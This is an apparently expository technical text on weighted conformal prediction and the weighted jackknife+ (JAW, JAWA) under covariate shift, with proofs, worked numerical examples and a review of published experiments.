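The weight at infinity matters in small samples. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives an example with ten equally weighted calibration points and a 90% target. Including the weight changes the rule's choice from the ninth smallest error to the tenth, which raises coverage from 9/11 (82%) to 10/11 (91%). In large samples the difference is negligible, as long as the squared weights have a finite average.

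### Weighted exchangeability

Random variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_{n+1}$ are *weighted exchangeable*, with weight functions $w_1,\dots,w_{n+1}$, if their joint density has the form

$$f(z_1,\dots,z_{n+1}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i(z_i)\cdot g(z_1,\dots,z_{n+1}),$$

where $g$ doesn't depend on the order of its arguments. If every weight function equals 1, this is ordinary exchangeability.

Data under covariate shift have this form. Write $p(x)\,p(y|x)$ for the density of a training point. The test point's density is $\tilde p(x)\,p(y|x)$, which equals $w(x)\,p(x)\,p(y|x)$ because the second factor is the same in both populations. The joint density of the $n$ training points and the test point is therefore

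$$w(x_{n+1}) \prod_{i=1}^{n+1} p(x_i)\,p(y_i|x_i).$$

The product is the same in any order, and all the asymmetry is in the single factor $w(x_{n+1})$. The training points therefore have weight functions equal to 1, and the test point has $w$. The procedure above also calculates $w$ for every calibration patient because $w$ belongs to the last position in the sequence, and the proof uses how plausible each patient would be in that position.

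### Why the weighted interval covers

Imagine that someone shuffles the files of all $n+1$ patients, outcomes included, and removes the hospital names. We know the set $\{z_1,\dots,z_{n+1}\}$ but not which file belongs to the new patient. There are $n!$ orderings that put file $j$ last, and each has density $w(x_j)\,g$, where $g$ is the same for all of them. Dividing by the sum over all orderings gives

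$$P\{Z_{n+1} = z_j \mid \text{the set}\} = \frac{n!\,w(x_j)\,g}{\sum_{k=1}^{n+1} n!\,w(x_k)\,g} = \frac{w(x_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n+1} w(x_k)} .$$

Given the set, the probability that point $j$ is the test point equals $j$'s normalised weight. In the example with an older new patient, the set has 15 younger and 5 older patients. Each younger patient is the new one with probability 1/35, and each older patient with probability 4/35.

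The model is fixed, so the set of files also determines the set of errors. The new patient's error is the error in file $j$ with probability $p_j$. Let $q$ be the $1-\alpha$ quantile of these $n+1$ errors under the weights $p_j$. By the definition of a quantile, the errors no larger than $q$ carry at least $1-\alpha$ of the weight, so the new patient's error is at most $q$ with at least that probability. This is true for every possible set, so it is also true on average over sets.

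This quantile uses the new patient's actual error, but the auditor has to use infinity in its place. The substitution never changes whether the interval covers the patient's outcome. If the actual error is above the quantile, replacing it with infinity doesn't change the quantile, so the interval still misses. If the error is at or below the quantile, replacing it cannot lower the quantile, so the interval still covers.

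The argument also applies to full conformal prediction, provided the training procedure ignores the order of the data. The weights depend only on inputs, so they are the same for every candidate outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the weights may also depend on the outcome. It covers *label shift*, where the frequencies of the outcomes change but the distribution of inputs for each outcome does not, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. They add that the general version is useful only where someone can estimate the ratio, which is mostly under covariate shift and label shift.

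*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* shows that the conditional probabilities give valid coverage for data with any joint density, even without weighted exchangeability. But without some structure, computing them requires knowing that density and evaluating it for every ordering of the data, and 20 patients have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings. Under covariate shift, the sums over orderings reduce to one weight per patient.

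The guarantee only bounds coverage from below. When there are no ties, ordinary split conformal prediction covers at most $1-\alpha + 1/(n+1)$ of the time, so its coverage can't far exceed the target in large samples. Tibshirani and colleagues found no comparable upper limit for the weighted version without further conditions on the weights, because a single point may carry a lot of weight. Suppose that, in a shuffled set, the smaller errors carry 69% of the weight and the next error carries 30%. To reach 90%, the quantile has to include that error, which raises coverage for this set to 99%.

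### What one needs to know about the ratio

Rescaling the weights, as in the step from 2.5 and 0.625 to 4 and 1, works in general. If $w(x)$ is known only up to a constant, as $c\,w(x)$, then $c$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of the normalised weights, and cancels. An auditor therefore needs only the ratios between patients' weights. This makes the method much easier to use, since the normalising constant of a density is often the hardest part to compute.

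The auditor can sometimes calculate the likelihood ratio without individual records from the new population. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital B that has measured no outcomes and asks hospital A for prediction intervals. For one sensitive yes-or-no variable, B is willing to reveal only the share of its patients with each value. If the remaining inputs have the same distribution within each group at both hospitals, the likelihood ratio depends only on the two hospitals' shares. The same reasoning gave the weights for the two age groups above. It would fail if, for example, the over-70s at the second hospital were also heavier than those at the first. When the shares are not enough to calculate the ratio, the auditor must estimate it, which adds another source of error.

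The theorem also requires the test distribution to put no probability where the training distribution has none, a condition known as *absolute continuity*. The proof writes the test density as $w(x)\,p(x)$, which is zero for any finite weight where $p(x) = 0$. If the condition failed, the formula would give zero density to some patients who do appear in the test data. Patients who appear only in the training data cause no problem because they have weight zero and drop out of the calculation. *KMM-CP* (2026) still starts from the 2019 theorem with the same condition.

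### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils. They predicted the scaled sound pressure level from five inputs: log frequency, angle of attack, chord length, air speed and the log of a thickness measured on the suction side. The noise level varies more at some input values than at others, so a change in the inputs can be expected to affect coverage.

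They split the data at random 5,000 times. Each time, a quarter of the data went into fitting a linear regression, another quarter (about 376 points) served for calibration, and the remaining half was the test set. To create a shifted test set, they drew points from the test half with replacement, with probabilities proportional to

$$w(x) = \exp(-x_1 + x_5),$$

where $x_1$ is the log frequency and $x_5$ the log thickness. With natural logarithms, this is the thickness divided by the frequency, so low frequencies and large thicknesses became more common. The target was 90%, and these were the average coverages:

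| Method | Test set | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | not shifted | 90.2% |
| Split conformal | shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted split conformal, true ratio | shifted | 90.8% |

Ordinary split conformal prediction produced equally long intervals in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common the test inputs are. Weighting restored the coverage. The resampling used only the inputs, and the exact weights were available, so both of the theorem's assumptions held by construction. The experiment therefore shows how much a moderate shift can reduce coverage and that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but a hospital can't count on either assumption.

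Weighting also doesn't improve the regression, which was fitted to the original mix of inputs. The weighted intervals were longer than ordinary ones based on a comparable amount of data. Tibshirani and colleagues left the regression unadjusted for simplicity, although methods exist for refitting a model to a shifted population.

### Effective sample size

The coverage of the weighted intervals varied more between splits than that of ordinary intervals without shift. Some variation is unavoidable because the margin depends on which points are in the calibration set. For ordinary split conformal prediction with $n$ calibration points, the standard deviation of coverage from this source is about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$. With 376 points and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is 1.5 percentage points, and with a quarter as many points it would be 3.1.

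Unequal weights have a similar effect to discarding data, because a few heavily weighted points largely determine the quantile. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*,

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)^2} .$$

The effective sample size $\hat n$ equals $n$ if all weights are the same and 1 if a single point has all the weight. For the 19 calibration patients above, the weights add up to 31 and their squares to 79, so $\hat n = 31^2/79$, or about 12.

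To check whether the smaller effective sample size $\hat n$ explained the extra spread in coverage, Tibshirani and colleagues ran ordinary split conformal prediction on the unshifted test set in each of the 5,000 splits, with only $\hat n$ randomly chosen calibration points. The distribution of coverage closely matched that of the weighted method, so they concluded that the smaller effective sample size fully explained the spread. They called the formula for $\hat n$ a popular heuristic, and *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) repeats it to explain the same loss of reliability.

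The match on the airfoil data does not carry over to every shift. Pournaderi derives the variance of coverage in large samples, which for a target of $1-\alpha$ is $\sigma^2/n$ with

$$\sigma^2 = \alpha^2 K^2 + (1-2\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the outcome falls outside the interval}\}\big].$$

The expectation is over the test population, and $K^2$ is the average squared weight in the training population, so $\hat n$ is roughly $n/K^2$. If a patient's weight is unrelated to whether the interval covers her, the formula reduces to $K^2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ and the effective sample size gives exactly the right answer. Otherwise, the formula's value depends on which patients' outcomes the interval misses.

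Pournaderi compares three shifts with the same $K^2$ of 16/7, so 1,000 calibration points have an effective sample size of 438 under each. At a 90% coverage target, $\sigma^2$ is 0.206 when the weights are unrelated to the errors, 0.246 when the large weights fall on large errors, and 0.114 when they fall on small ones. With 1,000 calibration points, the corresponding standard deviations of coverage are 1.4, 1.6 and 1.1 percentage points.

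The gap can be much larger when the shift concerns a small group. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), Pournaderi considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the training data and 1% of the test population, with a 95% target. Here $K^2$ is only 1.2, so the effective sample size is still 83% of the original. But if the subgroup also has the largest errors, $\sigma^2$ is 0.24, compared with 0.0475 without weighting, so coverage varies about as much as it would with a fifth of the data and no weighting. Auditors often worry about groups like this, which are rare in training and hard to predict. For them, a high effective sample size is weak evidence that the coverage they actually get is close to the target.

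### Why the theorem stops short of the jackknife+

Weighted split conformal prediction still needs calibration points that the model was not trained on. Prinster and colleagues point out that the 2019 theorem doesn't justify putting the same weights on leave-one-out residuals when an auditor has no such points. The theorem requires $n+1$ errors that all arise in the same way, so that the test point differs from the others only in its inputs. But each leave-one-out model is fitted to $n-1$ points, while the model used for the test point is fitted to all $n$. The resulting errors are therefore not weighted exchangeable under any choice of weights.

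The earlier model whose predictions depend on whether the number of training points is even or odd shows why. Its nine leave-one-out residuals were all 0, but the full model was off by 1. Any weighted quantile of those residuals is 0, unless the weight at infinity is large enough to make the quantile infinite. A weighted jackknife interval therefore either misses the outcome or is the whole real line.

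The tournament in the jackknife+ proof avoids the mismatch because all of its models are trained on $n-1$ points. Prinster and colleagues introduce the weights in the tournament's comparisons.

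## The weighted jackknife+ and its coverage guarantee

JAW keeps the leave-one-out models of the jackknife+ and changes how their intervals combine. The jackknife+ counts endpoints: with nine training points and $\alpha = 0.2$, its upper endpoint is the eighth smallest of the nine upper ends. JAW adds up weights instead, so a training patient of a kind that is common at the second hospital counts for more than one of a kind that is rare there. As Prinster and colleagues define it, the method goes as follows:

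1. Fit the $n$ leave-one-out models $\hat\mu_{-i}$ and compute their residuals $R_i$, as for the jackknife+.
2. Compute the likelihood ratio $w(X_i)$ for each training point.
3. For a new input $x$, compute $w(x)$ and the normalised weights $p_1(x),\dots,p_{n+1}(x)$, with the same formulas as in weighted split conformal prediction.
4. Compute the $n$ lower ends $\hat\mu_{-i}(x) - R_i$ and the $n$ upper ends $\hat\mu_{-i}(x) + R_i$.
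5. Add up the normalised weights of the upper ends, from the smallest upwards, until the total reaches $1-\alpha$. The upper end at that point is the upper endpoint of the interval.
6. Add up the normalised weights of the lower ends in the same way, from the largest downwards, to find the lower endpoint.

Step 5 places the new point's weight, $p_{n+1}(x)$, at infinity, and step 6 places it at minus infinity. If this weight exceeds $\alpha$, the other weights sum to less than $1-\alpha$, so the interval is the whole real line.

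To write this as a formula, let $\hat q^{w}\{v_i\}$ be the smallest value $v$ for which the training points with $v_i \le v$ have a total normalised weight of at least $1-\alpha$, or infinity if there is no such value. Then

$$\hat C^{\mathrm{JAW}}(x) = \Big[ -\hat q^{w}\big\{-(\hat\mu_{-i}(x) - R_i)\big\},\ \ \hat q^{w}\big\{\hat\mu_{-i}(x) + R_i\big\} \Big].$$

With equal weights, this is the jackknife+ interval. Prinster and colleagues write the lower endpoint as an $\alpha$ quantile, which gives a different, lower value only when a running total equals $1-\alpha$ exactly.

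### Nine points with unequal weights

In the nine-point example, points 4 and 7 have the largest residuals, 2.0 and 3.0. Suppose these two points each have a weight of 3, while the other seven training points and the new point each have a weight of 1. The weights then add up to $2 \times 3 + 7 + 1 = 14$, so each normalised weight is 3/14 or 1/14.

| Points | Lower ends | Upper ends | Running total, equal weights | Running total, JAW |
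|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 9.6 down to 8.5 | 10.2 up to 11.5 | 7/10 | 7/14 (50%) |
| 4 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 8/10 | 10/14 (71%) |
| 7 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 9/10 | 13/14 (93%) |
| New point | $-\infty$ | $\infty$ | 10/10 | 14/14 (100%) |

With equal weights, the running total reaches the required 80% at point 4, which gives the jackknife+ interval [8.2, 12.2]. With the new weights, the total at point 4 is only 71%. It passes 80% at point 7, so the JAW interval is [7.3, 13.3], which is 6.0 wide instead of 4.0.

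Point 7 alone raises the cumulative weight from 71% to 93%, so the interval would be the same for any $\alpha$ from 1/14 up to just under 4/14. With so few points, a single point with a large weight can determine the interval. If the new point's weight were above 3.25, the other points would have less than 80% of the total weight and the interval would be infinite.

### What the theorem assumes

The coverage guarantee for JAW has the following assumptions:

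- All the points are independent draws, and the new point's distribution differs from that of the training points by covariate shift alone.
- $\tilde P_X$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P_X$.
- The weights are the true likelihood ratio, up to a constant factor.
- The fitting algorithm ignores the order of its training data.

Under these assumptions, Prinster and colleagues prove that

$$P\{Y_{n+1} \in \hat C^{\mathrm{JAW}}(X_{n+1})\} \ge 1 - 2\alpha .$$

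The result holds for any sample size, any distribution of the data and any such algorithm, stable or not. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guaranteed coverage, which is again marginal, is 80%, the same as for the jackknife+ without a shift. No better guarantee is possible for all algorithms, because the theorem also covers the case of no shift, where the jackknife+ can have coverage close to $1-2\alpha$.

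*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* had already introduced a weighted jackknife+ whose weights do not depend on the data. That method allows any departure from exchangeability, but its guaranteed coverage is reduced by a coverage gap, which is bounded but usually not zero. JAW's guarantee has no such gap, but it holds only under covariate shift. Prinster and colleagues also considered using likelihood ratios as weights in the earlier framework, through its extension to data-dependent weights. The gap then depends on how much the distribution of the data changes when the new point is swapped with a training point. Under covariate shift this change can be so large that the framework guarantees only that coverage is at least zero, so JAW needed a separate proof.

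*Supplement to “JAWS”* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) extends the theorem to all weighted exchangeable data. Each $p_i$ becomes the conditional probability that point $i$ is the test point, given the unordered set. The extension is harder to use when the weights depend on the outcome, as they do under label shift, because the formula requires the new patient's unknown outcome. An auditor would have to compute an interval for each candidate dose and keep the doses that fall inside their own intervals.

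### The weight of the strange points

The proof starts from the same tournament as before, in which the point that is harder to predict wins each game. The weights change how much each win counts, but not which point wins. Point $i$ gets more credit for beating a point that is common in the test population than for beating a rare one, because that win is better evidence of how hard $i$ is to predict there.

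Let $p_1,\dots,p_{n+1}$ be the normalised weights. A point with positive weight is now *strange* if the points it beats have total normalised weight at least $1-\alpha$. Let $S$ be the set of strange points and $s$ their total normalised weight.

A strange point $i$ has weight $p_i$ itself and beats points with a weight of at least $1-\alpha$, which leaves at most $\alpha - p_i$ for the points it fails to beat. Now take every pair of strange points and multiply their two weights. In each pair, at least one point fails to beat the other, so the sum of these products is at most the sum, over all strange points, of $p_i$ times the weight of the points that $i$ fails to beat. Therefore

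$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(s^2 - \sum_{i \in S} p_i^2\Big) = \sum_{\{i,j\} \subset S} p_i p_j \ \le\ \sum_{i \in S} p_i(\alpha - p_i) = \alpha s - \sum_{i \in S} p_i^2 .$$

If there are any strange points, rearranging gives

$$s \le 2\alpha - \frac{\sum_{i \in S} p_i^2}{s} < 2\alpha .$$

So the strange points have at most $2\alpha$ of the total weight, whatever the data. If all weights equal $1/(n+1)$, every product is the same and the sum on the left counts pairs, so the bound becomes the earlier limit of $2\alpha(n+1) - 1$ strange points.

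To turn this weight into a probability, return to the shuffled files from the previous section, where the new patient is file $j$ with probability $p_j$. The files also determine the tournament. Because the fitting algorithm ignores order, the model without files $i$ and $j$ is the same whichever file belongs to the new patient. We therefore know which files are strange before we know which one is new, and

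$$P\{\text{the new point is strange} \mid \text{the set}\} = \sum_{j \in S} p_j \le 2\alpha .$$

This is true for every set of files, so it is also true on average.

As in the unweighted proof, a miss implies that the new point is strange. The new point beats every training point whose interval $\hat\mu_{-i}(X_{n+1}) \pm R_i$ excludes $Y_{n+1}$. When the JAW interval misses, these training points have a total normalised weight of at least $1-\alpha$ because of how JAW picks its endpoints. The new point also has positive weight because it came from the test population. The probability of a miss is therefore at most $2\alpha$.

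With the new point included, the nine-point example has two files of weight 3 and eight of weight 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a strange file must beat files with a total weight of at least 11.2. A file of weight 3 can't do this, because the other nine add up to only 11. For a file of weight 1, the others add up to 13, so it can lose to at most one other file, which must also have weight 1. At most three files can therefore be strange at once, which happens when they beat each other in a cycle. For any set with these weights, the probability of a miss is at most 3/14, or about 21%, well below the theorem's bound of 40%.

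### Why condition on the set

The published proof uses a different argument to get from the weight of the strange points to the probability of a miss. Prinster and colleagues put the results of the tournament in a matrix whose entry for $i$ and $j$ is $w(X_i)w(X_j)$ if $i$ beats $j$ and zero otherwise. They assert that reordering the points doesn't change the distribution of this matrix, and conclude that any training point is as likely to be strange as the new one.

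That is not generally true under covariate shift. Take the two hospitals where 20% and 50% of patients are over 70, and suppose the model always makes larger errors on the older patients and all the errors form a single ranking. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a large sample, the strange patients are those whose errors would rank in the top tenth at the second hospital. They are all over 70, and they make up a fifth of that age group. So a new patient is strange with probability $0.5 \times 0.2 = 10\%$, but a training patient is strange with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$.

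The published proof still reaches the correct bound. After mistakenly equating the two probabilities, it averages the training points' probabilities using the normalised weights. It then moves these weights inside the expectation, as if a patient's weight were unrelated to whether she is strange. In the example, this second mistake replaces 4% with 10%, which undoes the first.

In the supplement, Prinster and colleagues give a longer version of the argument. They correctly derive that, given the set, the new patient is file $i$ with probability $p_i$. But they then wrongly apply the same probabilities to the training positions, each of which contains file $i$ with probability $(1-p_i)/n$.

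Conditioning on the set is safer because it requires only the probabilities for the last position, which follow directly from weighted exchangeability. The proof then needs no claim about how often training points are strange. This change does not affect the theorem.

### Tests on five datasets

Prinster and colleagues tested JAW on five datasets from the UCI repository. They created the covariate shift by drawing test points with probabilities proportional to an exponential function of the inputs, as in the 2019 airfoil experiment. For the three datasets with many inputs, they used principal components, the combinations of inputs along which the data vary most.

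| Dataset | Points | Inputs | What the weights depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 1,503 | 5 | The first and last inputs |
| Red wine quality | 1,599 | 11 | The first and last inputs |
| Wave energy converters | 2,000 | 48 | One component of the 32 location inputs and one of the 16 absorbed-power inputs |
| Superconductivity | 2,000 | 81 | The first component of all inputs |
| Communities and crime | 1,994 | 99 | The first two components of all inputs |

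Each run used 200 random training points and a test set of about 650 to 900 points, half the size of the remaining data. To make the shifts comparable, the strength of each was set so that the effective sample size of the training data fell from 200 to about 50, averaged over 1,000 random splits. The models were neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees), and the coverage target was 90%.

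They compared JAW with seven other methods: the naive interval from training residuals, the jackknife, the jackknife+, the jackknife-minmax, CV+, split conformal prediction and weighted split conformal prediction. Only the last has a guarantee under covariate shift. JAW and weighted split conformal prediction received the true weights, so the assumptions of their theorems held by construction. The experiments measured how far JAW's actual coverage was from its guaranteed 80%.

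The JAW, minmax and weighted split intervals had average coverage above 90% on all five datasets with both models. Prinster and colleagues show these averages only in a chart. JAW's intervals were generally narrower than the minmax intervals, and their median widths were similar to those of weighted split.

The jackknife+'s coverage fell below the target level in most of the comparisons. It did so again in a separate set of 1,000 runs on the airfoil data, with the same weight function as in the 2019 experiment, while JAW's coverage did not.

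In an earlier version of the paper, Prinster and colleagues give the number of runs behind the main averages as 200 in the text but 1,000 in the chart's caption. The revised version of January 2023 has 1,000 in both places. The difference hardly affects the conclusions, because if coverage varies between runs with a standard deviation of three to six percentage points, the average over even 200 runs has a standard error of less than half a point.

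### How much coverage varies between runs

JAW and weighted split differed more clearly in how consistent their coverage was. Prinster and colleagues computed the coverage in each of 1,000 runs and report its variance:

| Dataset | Model | Weighted split | JAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | Neural network | 0.0022 | 0.0010 |
| Airfoil | Random forest | 0.0023 | 0.0019 |
| Wine | Neural network | 0.0019 | 0.0013 |
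| Wine | Random forest | 0.0017 | 0.0015 |
| Wave | Neural network | 0.0030 | 0.0005 |
| Wave | Random forest | 0.0029 | 0.0014 |
| Superconductivity | Neural network | 0.0040 | 0.0021 |
| Superconductivity | Random forest | 0.0035 | 0.0030 |
| Communities | Neural network | 0.00194 | 0.00189 |
| Communities | Random forest | 0.0021 | 0.0014 |

For the neural network on the airfoil data, these variances correspond to standard deviations of 4.7 percentage points for weighted split and 3.2 for JAW. An auditor normally has one training sample, so the spread of coverage matters as well as its average. If coverage averaged exactly 90% and followed a normal distribution, it would fall below 85% in about 14% of audits with weighted split and 6% with JAW. With 650 test points, chance in the choice of those points would account for only about 0.00014 of either variance.

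JAW had lower variance than weighted split in all ten comparisons, which Prinster and colleagues attribute to JAW not splitting the data. Weighted split had only 100 of the 200 points for calibration, with an effective sample size of about 25, while JAW had a residual for all 200 points, with an effective sample size of about 50. By the usual rough formula, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ divided by the effective sample size, the variances should be 0.0036 for weighted split and 0.0018 for JAW, a ratio of 2.

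The actual ratios run from 1.03 to 6, both for the neural network, on the communities data and the wave data respectively. So the split probably explains why JAW did better in general, but it doesn't predict by how much in a particular case. JAW's 200 refits of the neural network on the communities data barely improved consistency.

### The shift that did no harm

On the wave data, Prinster and colleagues strengthened the shift in steps, with 100 runs at each level, and neither JAW nor the unweighted jackknife+ lost coverage at any level. On the superconductivity data, the jackknife+ lost a lot of coverage with the random forest but only a little with the neural network.

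They conjecture that the jackknife+ loses coverage when a shift makes hard-to-predict points more common, but may keep it otherwise. The exponential weights make some rare kinds of input common, but those inputs aren't necessarily hard to predict. If the rare wave inputs were easy to predict, the jackknife+ intervals would still be wide enough.

In the nine-point example, for instance, suppose that points 1 and 3, whose residuals are only 0.5 and 0.3, have weight 3 instead of points 4 and 7. The total is still 14, but the running total for the upper ends is now 11/14 (79%) at 11.5 and 12/14 (86%) at 12.2. The lower ends behave the same way, so JAW returns [8.2, 12.2], the same interval as the unweighted jackknife+.

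The conditioning argument supports part of the conjecture. The unweighted tournament has at most $2\alpha(n+1) - 1$ strange points, and given the set of files, the probability that the new patient is one of them equals their total normalised weight. If the average weight of the strange points is no greater than that of the other points, this probability is below $2\alpha$, and the jackknife+ guarantee still holds under the shift.

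It is unclear whether this happened on the wave data, because Prinster and colleagues did not report how the errors there vary with the weights. They say the explanation needs further investigation. An auditor can check this relationship in her own data before any new outcomes arrive, since she has both the leave-one-out residuals and the weights. If the large residuals fall mostly on lightly weighted points, she has some reason to expect that weighting will change little.

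### JAW or weighted split

Prinster, Saria and Liu (2023) argue in *JAWS-X* that weighted split makes the model less accurate and the intervals too wide because it holds back labelled data. The 2022 experiments support this only weakly, since JAW and weighted split had similar median widths even though the weighted split models had half as much training data. JAW's main advantage in those experiments was its lower variance.

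The two methods also have different coverage guarantees. Both ran with $\alpha = 0.1$, which guarantees 90% coverage for weighted split but only 80% for JAW. JAW would need $\alpha = 0.05$ to guarantee 90%, and its intervals would then be wider than those in the charts.

It would also return infinite intervals more often. With 200 training points and weights that average 1, the new point's normalised weight exceeds 0.1 when $w(x)$ is above about 22, but it exceeds 0.05 when $w(x)$ is above about 10.5. Weighted split, with half of the 200 points used for calibration and $\alpha = 0.1$, has almost the same limit, about 11, so JAW with $\alpha$ halved would return infinite intervals about as often as weighted split.

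Weighting the jackknife-minmax guarantees the full $1-\alpha$ coverage without a split. Its proof extends to weights just as easily, and bounds the total weight of the strange points by $\alpha$. For the nine points with weights of 3 on points 4 and 7, the weighted margin at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 3.0, so the interval is $[9.8 - 3.0,\ 10.3 + 3.0] = [6.8, 13.3]$, with guaranteed coverage of 80%. But JAW with $\alpha = 0.1$ has the same guarantee and a slightly narrower interval, $[7.3, 13.3]$. The minmax intervals in the experiments were unweighted, so they had no guarantee under the shift.

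An auditor's choice depends mostly on whether she has labelled cases that were not used to build the finished model. If she has enough of them from the original population, weighted split is the better method. It needs no refitting, its intervals are centred on the predictions clinicians receive, and it guarantees the full $1-\alpha$ coverage.

If all the labels have been used for training, weighted split would require fitting a new model to part of the data, and its intervals would describe that model's errors. Each of JAW's models is trained on all but one patient, so it approximates the finished model much more closely. With a few hundred records, I expect most auditors would accept JAW's weaker formal guarantee for this closer match, since average coverage stayed above 90% in all ten comparisons. With the 2,534 patients in Seoul, splitting the data would reduce accuracy less, while JAW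 would require 2,534 fits.

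## Avoiding a refit for every data point

Leaving one patient out of 2,534 usually changes a fitted model very little. For some models, an auditor can calculate that change from the finished model alone by using *influence functions*, which are derivatives of the model's fitted parameters with respect to the weights on its training points. The alternative is to refit the model fewer times.

### Parameters as a function of data weights

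Suppose training minimises a sum of losses, one for each training point, possibly with a penalty on large parameters. We can multiply the loss of point $i$ by a weight $\omega_i$, which is 1 in ordinary training. (These weights are unrelated to the likelihood ratio.) The fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ are then a function of the weights, and leaving out point $i$ means lowering $\omega_i$ from 1 to 0. If the function is smooth, a Taylor series around the finished fit approximates the parameters fitted without point $i$.

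Let $g_i$ be the gradient of point $i$'s loss at $\hat\theta$, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training objective. The first-order approximation is

$$\hat\theta_{-i} \approx \hat\theta + H^{-1} g_i .$$

At the minimum, the gradients of all the losses and the penalty add up to zero. Without point $i$ they add up to $-g_i$, so the parameters must move until the remaining gradients add up to zero again. The parameters move further in directions where the objective curves less, which is why the formula divides by the curvature.

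Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, extended this to any order $r$:

$$\hat\theta_{-i}^{(r)} = \hat\theta + \sum_{k=1}^{r} \frac{1}{k!}\,\delta^k_{-i}\hat\theta ,$$

where $\delta^k_{-i}\hat\theta$ is the $k$-th derivative of the parameters in the direction of removing point $i$. The second-order term corrects for two things that the first-order formula ignores. The curvature changes as the parameters move, and removing point $i$ also removes its own contribution to the curvature. Each derivative follows from the lower ones and the same matrix $H$, so the computer has to factorise $H$ only once for all $n$ points.

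For example, suppose a model predicts 5 mg for everyone, the average dose of its ten training patients. One of them needs 9.5 mg, and without her the average is 4.5 mg. The series approximates this as 4.55 mg at first order, 4.505 mg at second order and 4.5005 mg at third order. For this model with $n$ training patients, each extra order divides the error by $n$.

### From the jackknife+ to JAWA

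Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Discriminative Jackknife*, used influence functions to compute jackknife+ intervals for neural networks without refitting, assuming independent data from a single distribution. They wanted intervals that are wider where the model is less accurate. The width varies because the leave-one-out predictions differ from one another more at some inputs than at others, while the leave-one-out residuals are the same for every new input. Their second-order formula keeps the correction for the lost curvature of point $i$ and drops the correction for changing curvature. They found second-order terms accurate enough in practice.

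In JAWA, Prinster and colleagues replace each leave-one-out model $\hat\mu_{-i}$ with the model whose parameters are $\hat\theta_{-i}^{(r)}$. They use it to compute both the residual on point $i$ and the prediction for the new input, and then combine the endpoints with the same normalised likelihood-ratio weights as in JAW.

The coverage guarantee is again $1-2\alpha$, but only in the limit, as either the number of training points $n$ or the order $r$ goes to infinity. It requires covariate shift, absolute continuity and the true weights, as before, and also several conditions on the training objective. Informally, these are:

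- The fitted parameters are a local minimum, where the gradient is zero.
- The objective is strongly convex near this minimum, so that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount.
- The derivatives needed for the series, up to one order beyond $r$, exist and are bounded.

If these conditions hold uniformly for all $n$, the difference between the approximate and refitted parameters shrinks at the rate $n^{-(r+1)/2}$, or $n^{-(r+1)}$ under a stronger condition.

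A guarantee that holds only as $n$ goes to infinity is weak support for JAWA. The rate still goes to zero for $r=0$, when every "leave-one-out" model is just the model trained on all the data. Intervals built from weighted training residuals would therefore have the same asymptotic guarantee, although with 200 points those residuals can be far too small. Under these conditions overfitting disappears as $n$ grows, so the theorem gives an auditor with a few hundred records no reason to prefer JAWA to the naive interval.

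A bound on the approximation error would make a finite-sample guarantee possible. If each approximate model's predictions are within $\varepsilon$ of the refitted model's, both at the left-out point and at the new input, then each endpoint is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. Widening the JAWA interval by $2\varepsilon$ on each side makes it contain the JAW interval, so it has JAW's guarantee. *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* enlarges its residuals on the same principle. Giordano and colleagues give finite-sample bounds on the error in the parameters, under assumptions that an auditor can check on the data. But the auditor would have to turn these into bounds on the error in the predictions, which Prinster and colleagues did not attempt.

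### Letting the order grow

The proof for the other limit, in which $r$ grows while $n$ stays fixed, has a gap. The error bound has the form $C_r\, n^{-(r+1)/2}$, where the constant $C_r$ may depend on $r$. Prinster and colleagues let $r$ go to infinity in the rate without bounding these constants. The constant doesn't matter when $r$ is fixed and $n$ grows, but when $n$ is fixed, the bound goes to zero only if $C_r$ grows more slowly than $n^{(r+1)/2}$.

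In the example of the average dose, the constant is the same for every order and the series converges. But smoothness and strong convexity don't ensure this in general. Take an objective with one parameter,

$$\frac{\theta^4}{4} + \frac{\theta^2}{2} + 2\theta - 4\,\omega\,\theta ,$$

where $-4\theta$ is the loss of the point to be removed. The second derivative is $3\theta^2 + 1$, so the objective is strongly convex everywhere, and all its derivatives exist. The minimum is at 1 with the point included ($\omega = 1$) and at $-1$ without it ($\omega = 0$). The approximations of orders 1 to 5 are 0, −0.75, −1.63, −2.80 and −4.46. The second order comes closest to the true value of −1, and every further term makes the result worse.

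The series fails here because one point has a large effect on the fit. This is unusual in a large dataset, but more of a concern under covariate shift. The points with the largest likelihood ratios are often in regions where training data is sparse, and individual points affect the fit most in those regions. The approximation may therefore be worst for the points that JAWA weights most heavily.

### Whether neural networks meet the conditions

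Neural network training often stops before the gradient reaches zero, and some common networks have kinks where the second derivative doesn't exist. Strong convexity is the hardest condition to meet. The network in the JAWA experiments had one hidden layer of 25 units, or about 2,500 parameters for the 99 inputs of the communities data. With 200 training points, the parameters can move in many directions with almost no effect on the fit, so the objective has almost no curvature in those directions. The formula divides by the curvature, so the changes it calculates can be enormous.

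To deal with this, Prinster and colleagues penalized the squared size of the parameters, partly because Basu and colleagues had found in 2020 that first-order influence functions for neural networks are unreliable without such a penalty. They also added a damping term to the Hessian so that its smallest eigenvalue, the curvature in the flattest direction, was at least 0.5.

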